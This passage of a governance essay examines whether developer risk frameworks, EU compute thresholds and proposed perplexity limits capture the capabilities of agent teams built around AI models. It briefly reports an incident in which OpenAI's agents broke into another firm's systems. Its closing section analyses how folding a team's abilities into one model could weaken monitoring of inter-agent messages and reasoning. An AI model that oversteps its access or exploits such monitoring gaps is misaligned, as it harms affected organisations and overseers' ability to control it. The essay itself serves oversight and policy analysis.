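A three-month error in an estimate matters little to a forecaster, but a developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards has more at stake, because anyone with access can build a team of agents around the model after release. Whether testing against a risk threshold accounts for what such a team can do depends on what the testers run, which scaffold and token budget they allow, and how much margin they leave for later improvement.

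### The developers' own frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. The most serious level for cybersecurity is "Critical", which OpenAI restated the definition of in August 2026. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

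The definition excludes human help but not help from other agents, so a team running on the model would seem to count. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concludes that GPT-6 Astra meets the threshold, meaning that it has these abilities "with the right tools and access". That is a judgement about a model in a scaffold. But the right tools could be one command line or several hundred agents, and the definition sets no token budget. Two testers could apply it to the same model and reach different conclusions because one spent $100 per attempt and the other $10,000.

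OpenAI's margin in this case was its willingness to act on incomplete evidence. In August it said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this preliminary evidence and the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another firm's systems, added urgency to the company's work on safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI is also changing the framework itself, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that it announced this on the same day as that post.

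Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all concentrate on assessing and reducing risks before a model's release. They cite the 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, so they have inside knowledge of at least one of these frameworks.

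They call any improvement that does not come from the base model a *non-model gain* and divide these gains by source. Inference gain comes from more compute at run time, systems gain from scaffolds and tools, and asset gain from restricted data or equipment. A team's advantage can include all three. The part that one agent could match with the team's token budget is inference gain, the part that still needs teamwork is systems gain, and the part that depends on a document only one member is allowed to open is asset gain.

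Goemans and colleagues write that developers usually try to anticipate scaffolds when they test, but cannot predict everything that outsiders will build. *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, is harsher, and its abstract groups developers' scaling policies with the EU's AI Act as rules that assume training determines capability. That criticism fits laws much better than it fits OpenAI's practice, since the company's verdict on Astra depended on tools that the model uses after training.

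### Lines drawn in training compute

The AI Act gives extra duties to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model can fall into this class because evaluations show "high impact capabilities" or because the European Commission decides that it has them (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The Act also presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Caputo expects this threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because officials with limited staff need a cutoff to decide which models to examine.

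The Act covers "models", not "systems" or "agents". A start-up that builds a team around somebody else's model adds nothing to that model's training compute, so the team's capability does not affect whether the model crosses the threshold. Caputo saw the draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which spells out the duties, as an attempt to close this gap. Goemans and colleagues note that the Code requires monitoring after a model's release, when outsiders build scaffolds around it.

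Ord gave the best-known argument against training-compute thresholds in his Forethought essay. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual computing on a task might perform like one trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP. His rule of thumb treats each tenfold increase in computing on a task as equivalent to adding 0.7 to the exponent of training compute, which gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8.

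Caparelli Piochi's example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Ord's rule shows how much extra run-time computing would lift R1 to the level of a model on the European line:

1. The line is 10²⁵ / (3.5 × 10²⁴) ≈ 2.9 times R1's training compute, or 0.46 orders of magnitude.
2. 0.46 / 0.7 = 0.65 orders of magnitude at run time.
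3. 10^0.65 ≈ 4.5 times the usual tokens.

A team like Claude Research, with 3.75 times the tokens of one agent, would fall just short. But the rule overstated the lead of both systems checked in the previous section. With the weight of 0.15 that fitted GPT-5.2 Pro, R1 would need about 1,100 times the tokens. Ord also softened the claim in a later version of the essay, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), writing that the shift would "potentially undermine" compute thresholds rather than "derail" them.

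R1 is also an awkward example for an argument about run-time compute alone, because much of its strength comes from reinforcement learning during training, which taught it to use long reasoning well.

Adding run-time computing to the legal total would not help much. By Ord's rough figures, a model of GPT-4's size trains on 10¹³ tokens. A team that made 500 calls to such a model, each producing 10,000 tokens, would generate 5 million tokens, about one two-millionth of that number. The run-time computing of agents can far exceed a model's training budget, as Caparelli Piochi says, but on these figures only when added up across a great many users. A rule aimed at one dangerous task would need a limit per task.

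Ord objects that a limit on run-time computing would regulate how each customer uses a model, whereas the current thresholds identify dangerous models, which keep their classification whoever holds them. Regulators can more easily monitor a few companies training large models than millions of customers running them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that most chip-based controls were designed for training and that no comprehensive framework yet exists for governing run-time computing. Monitors can currently distinguish training from use by the pattern of computation, but the two may become harder to tell apart.

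Ord sketches a fix that still sets thresholds for models themselves. The rules would cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and models above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, that were trained to benefit from long reasoning. He concedes that this is more complicated and less clear-cut. Since developers now train most leading models to reason, the lower threshold would in practice apply to nearly all of them.

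Lower training compute thresholds are already under discussion. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines a proposal from MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The proposal would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to declare those above 10²² FLOP.

Absorption can escape a compute threshold even more easily than a team can. AgentArk trained its student models on about 2 million traces. If each trace had 2,000 tokens and came from a model with 32 billion weights, and the model did two operations per weight for every token, generating the traces took about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/40,000 of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if a regulator counted all of this as training compute, the total would hardly change.

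Ord thinks heavy run-time computing inside a training programme would reach the European threshold. But he reads the Act as requiring oversight only when the developer deploys the model, so it would not cover the hidden rounds of amplification and distillation that he worries about.

### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI proposed a different yardstick in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing developers' models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is the company's chief scientist. For a text of *n* tokens,

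perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ )

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it. A model that gave every token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, and one that gave each a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better. Mint's *Explained* quotes his proposal that developers commit to limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches an agreed milestone.

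Risk thresholds based on perplexity have an advantage over those based on compute, because perplexity reflects efficiency gains that a threshold in FLOP misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter post that calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure of intelligence, quotes a METR employee who prefers it to compute because much recent progress came from using compute more efficiently.

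For agent teams, a perplexity threshold is no better than a compute threshold. A scaffold leaves the weights unchanged, so a team has exactly the perplexity of its model. Pachocki acknowledges the same problem with chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. Perplexity also wouldn't reflect team abilities that a later model absorbs through reinforcement learning, because that training comes after pretraining, the stage that perplexity measures. Models could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while a team gained 20 points and while its successor learned to do without the team. Pachocki responds that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would have to measure whatever teams add.

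### Three reforms and their limits

Caparelli Piochi pairs each of three gaps in present rules with a reform:

| Gap | Proposed reform |
|---|---|
| A model below the compute line performs like one above it when it reasons for longer | The developer declares the largest reasoning budget per call that customers can set |
| Tests at a fixed budget go out of date when the developer raises the budget | Testers run dangerous-capability evaluations at the largest budget available in use |
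| Auditors cannot see hidden reasoning, and visible reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer | Developers log full reasoning for high-risk applications and show it to auditors on request |

He suggests adding them to the EU's Code of Practice as technical annexes. His example is a cybersecurity agent built on a model below the threshold. Tested alone at a standard budget, the model looks safe. With web access and the ability to run code, it maps a target's weak points, tries attacks and looks up newly published flaws.

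The budget reforms would improve the testing of single reasoning models more than the testing of teams. A limit per call does not cap a team's total token use, because the team can always make more calls. With a limit of 100,000 tokens per call, 45 agents making 100 calls each could still use 450 million tokens. To cover teams, a developer would have to declare a budget per task or per customer, and a customer with several accounts could get around either limit. Where anyone can download the weights, no provider controls the budget, and Caparelli Piochi proposes disclosure in the model's documentation instead.

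He also writes that none of the reforms depends on a research breakthrough, yet lists faithful reasoning logs as an open research problem. Developers could start logging now, but the logs would not necessarily show auditors why a model acted as it did.

The most important limit for this topic, which he acknowledges, is that the reforms do not cover distillation, through which a model below the threshold can inherit a stronger system's abilities without using extra computing at run time. He would handle it separately, by making developers disclose where their training data came from. If a disclosure showed that a model had learned from a team's transcripts, the team's score would be directly relevant to testing the model.

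Goemans and colleagues would place some duties outside the model developer. A company whose coding agent is much more capable than the model inside it would run its own dangerous-capability tests. Cloud providers might look for sudden spikes in computing use, though Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse would be noticeable and see legal obstacles to reading customers' data. They acknowledge that critics could call these proposals premature and likely to produce inconsistent rules, but reply that waiting until model-level rules have failed would leave no alternative ready. Google DeepMind would benefit if other companies shared the responsibility, but a system provider does know its own scaffold best.

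### Do evaluators understate what models can do?

Whether such measures are worthwhile depends partly on how much ordinary tests underestimate what a model can do. Goemans and colleagues cite Google's Big Sleep, which gave a model a code browser and a debugger and became the first language-model agent to discover an unknown security flaw. Outside groups have since built systems for the same work, and a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate scaffold around Claude Code in autumn 2025. An evaluator has a few weeks and a fixed budget, while outsiders can keep trying for as long as the model is available. Once one of them finds a good scaffold, others can freely copy it. Similarly, two settings nearly tripled the ARC-AGI-3 score of a model OpenAI had already released.

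Those on the other side of the dispute argue that reinforcement learning now provides most of the gains that clever scaffolds used to provide. They say a developer who has trained a model on thousands of programming tasks has already brought out most of its ability there, and a tester can use those scores as a rough upper bound for messier work. The ServiceNow experiment, in which a plain command line did about as well as a browser or better, fits this view. Goemans and colleagues also report the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve, since the striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They agree that the model matters but reply that cheaper scaffolds let more people reach a given level of danger, even if the highest level does not change.

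Goemans and colleagues expect complex scaffolds to add more to a better model, but Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams add less on tasks the single agent already does well. Both can be right, because a better model leaves little for a scaffold to add on old tasks and makes one worth building for harder tasks. Risk thresholds concern those harder tasks, so a small scaffold gain on last year's test gives little reassurance about risk.

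The answer probably also depends on the type of risk. Someone attacking a computer learns at once whether the attack worked, so a test that allows only one attempt badly understates the danger. In biology, checking an answer may take weeks of laboratory work, so repeated attempts add less risk.

### Four rules on one case

Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 50% on a test of dangerous skills. Its current model scores 30% alone and 55% as a team. The next model will be ready in three months. It will score 55% alone if it absorbs the team's gain and only 35% if it does not, though in that case its team will still pass 50%. Safeguards take four months to build, and the developer holds back any model that needs them until they are ready.

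| Rule | When it triggers | If the gain is absorbed | If it is not absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the bare model | Month 3, or never | The next model waits until month 7; until then, teams on the current model run without safeguards | No safeguards at all, though teams on both models pass 50% |
| Bare model plus 10 points | Month 3, or never | Same as above | Same as above |
| Bare model plus 25 points | Month 0 | The current model waits four months and the next one waits one month | Same delays, and the safeguards are still needed for teams |
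| Test the best available team | Month 0 | The current model waits four months and the next one waits one month | Same delays, and the safeguards are still needed for teams |
| Treat the team's score as a warning about the next model | Preparation starts in month 0 | The current model goes out at once and the next one waits one month; teams on the current model run without safeguards | Preparation is wasted on the next model alone, and teams on both models run without safeguards |

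A margin would have to be at least 20 points to work here, and the developer has no reliable way to choose it in advance. In the six tests by Kim, Gu and colleagues, the best kind of team gained 28 points on financial research and lost 22 on a Minecraft task. A 25-point margin would have been slightly too small for financial research and would have raised a false alarm on the Minecraft task.

Testing the best team avoids guessing, but somebody has to build the team and pay for its tokens. The developer also has to test the single agent, which sometimes scores higher. Trying many scaffolds creates false alarms because the best of many scores is partly luck, so the developer should test the winner again on new tasks. Even then, an outsider may build a better team next month. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time,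 which is easier to answer. A team that costs $10,000 per attempt might then count when assessing the risk from a state but not from a lone criminal.

The warning rule delays releases least, and it is the only one that uses the absorption argument. Whether early preparation pays depends on *q*, the chance that the next model will cross the threshold alone. Let *L* be the benefit of having the safeguards three months sooner if it does, and *P* the cost of preparing for nothing if it does not. Preparing early is worthwhile when

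*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *P*, or *q* > *P* / (*P* + *L*)

Suppose the benefit of acting on a warning, if the next model does cross the threshold, is three times the effort wasted if it doesn't. A 25% chance of crossing is then enough to justify acting. The cause doesn't matter for this decision, because a model that crosses the threshold through general progress is as dangerous as one that crosses it by learning from an agent team. A developer can act on the warning without settling how much of the five-step argument is true.

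Goemans and colleagues come close to this rule when they recommend forecasting the gap between a base model and its enhanced versions for early warning of when models may cross a threshold. They think this is most promising for gains from extra run-time computing and harder for gains from scaffolds, and they say that frameworks cannot yet rely on it. The lead times in the previous section support their caution, since many were shorter than the four months we assume it takes to build safeguards.

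The warning rule alone doesn't protect against today's teams, so it works best alongside a test of the best team. Some safeguards, such as limiting how many agents a customer can run or watching for spikes in computing, will stop working once a single model can do the job with an ordinary amount of computing. If the team used 3.75 times as many tokens as one agent, the same chips could also run 3.75 times as many workers once a single model matched the team. A developer preparing for the next model should therefore prefer safeguards that respond to what the model is doing, such as refusing to write an attack.

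### When agents no longer need to write to each other

Absorption may also remove something that helps people supervise teams. This is an inference, since none of the experiments described so far measured it.

Agents in a team have to write to one another, so in Claude Research a person or a monitoring program can read the lead agent's instructions and the subagents' findings, and can stop a request before an agent acts on it. If training moves this division of work into one model, the training method determines how much stays readable. Reinforcement learning keeps a chain of thought, and Kim, Lai and colleagues found passages in such chains that read like a conversation. In the cycle Ord describes, the new model learns to give the final answer without the hidden reasoning, which leaves no exchange to read.

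Even if a single model's chain of thought survives, a supervisor may learn less from it than from the messages between agents. A subagent acts on the instructions it receives, so they must contain much of what it needs, whereas a single model doesn't have to write everything down. Caparelli Piochi points to evidence that visible reasoning can differ from what determines an answer, and that outside auditors cannot see the hidden reasoning of closed models. He also wants developers to disclose training that rewards individual reasoning steps, because it can make the reasoning less faithful. AgentArk's reinforcement learning method rewarded individual steps, and it was the method that worked best when a model learned from copies of itself.

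Teams are not transparent by default, however. Caparelli Piochi notes that their reasoning is scattered over many calls and tool outputs, and that nobody systematically keeps it. A subagent that reports only its conclusion hides most of its work from the lead agent and anyone reading the messages. One long record from a single model could be easier to store and search, provided the developer shares it.

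Boundaries between agents also limit what each can do. The tools for governing agents that Goemans and colleagues list include access limits, unique identifiers and communication rules. A hospital could let one agent read patient records and another send email. Leaking records by email would then require a message between the agents, which a filter could inspect. A single agent doing both jobs would need both permissions, and the hospital would have to check its tool calls instead. The saving from using one agent gives the hospital a reason to grant both permissions.

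In its November statement, OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, and proposes making monitorability the main condition for passing the first shared threshold. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's new token-level monitoring, mandatory for its most capable training runs, adds roughly 20% to the computing. If monitoring added the same share in everyday use, a monitored single agent would still need only about a third of the computing of a team that uses 3.75 times as many tokens, so the developer would still have a reason to replace the team.
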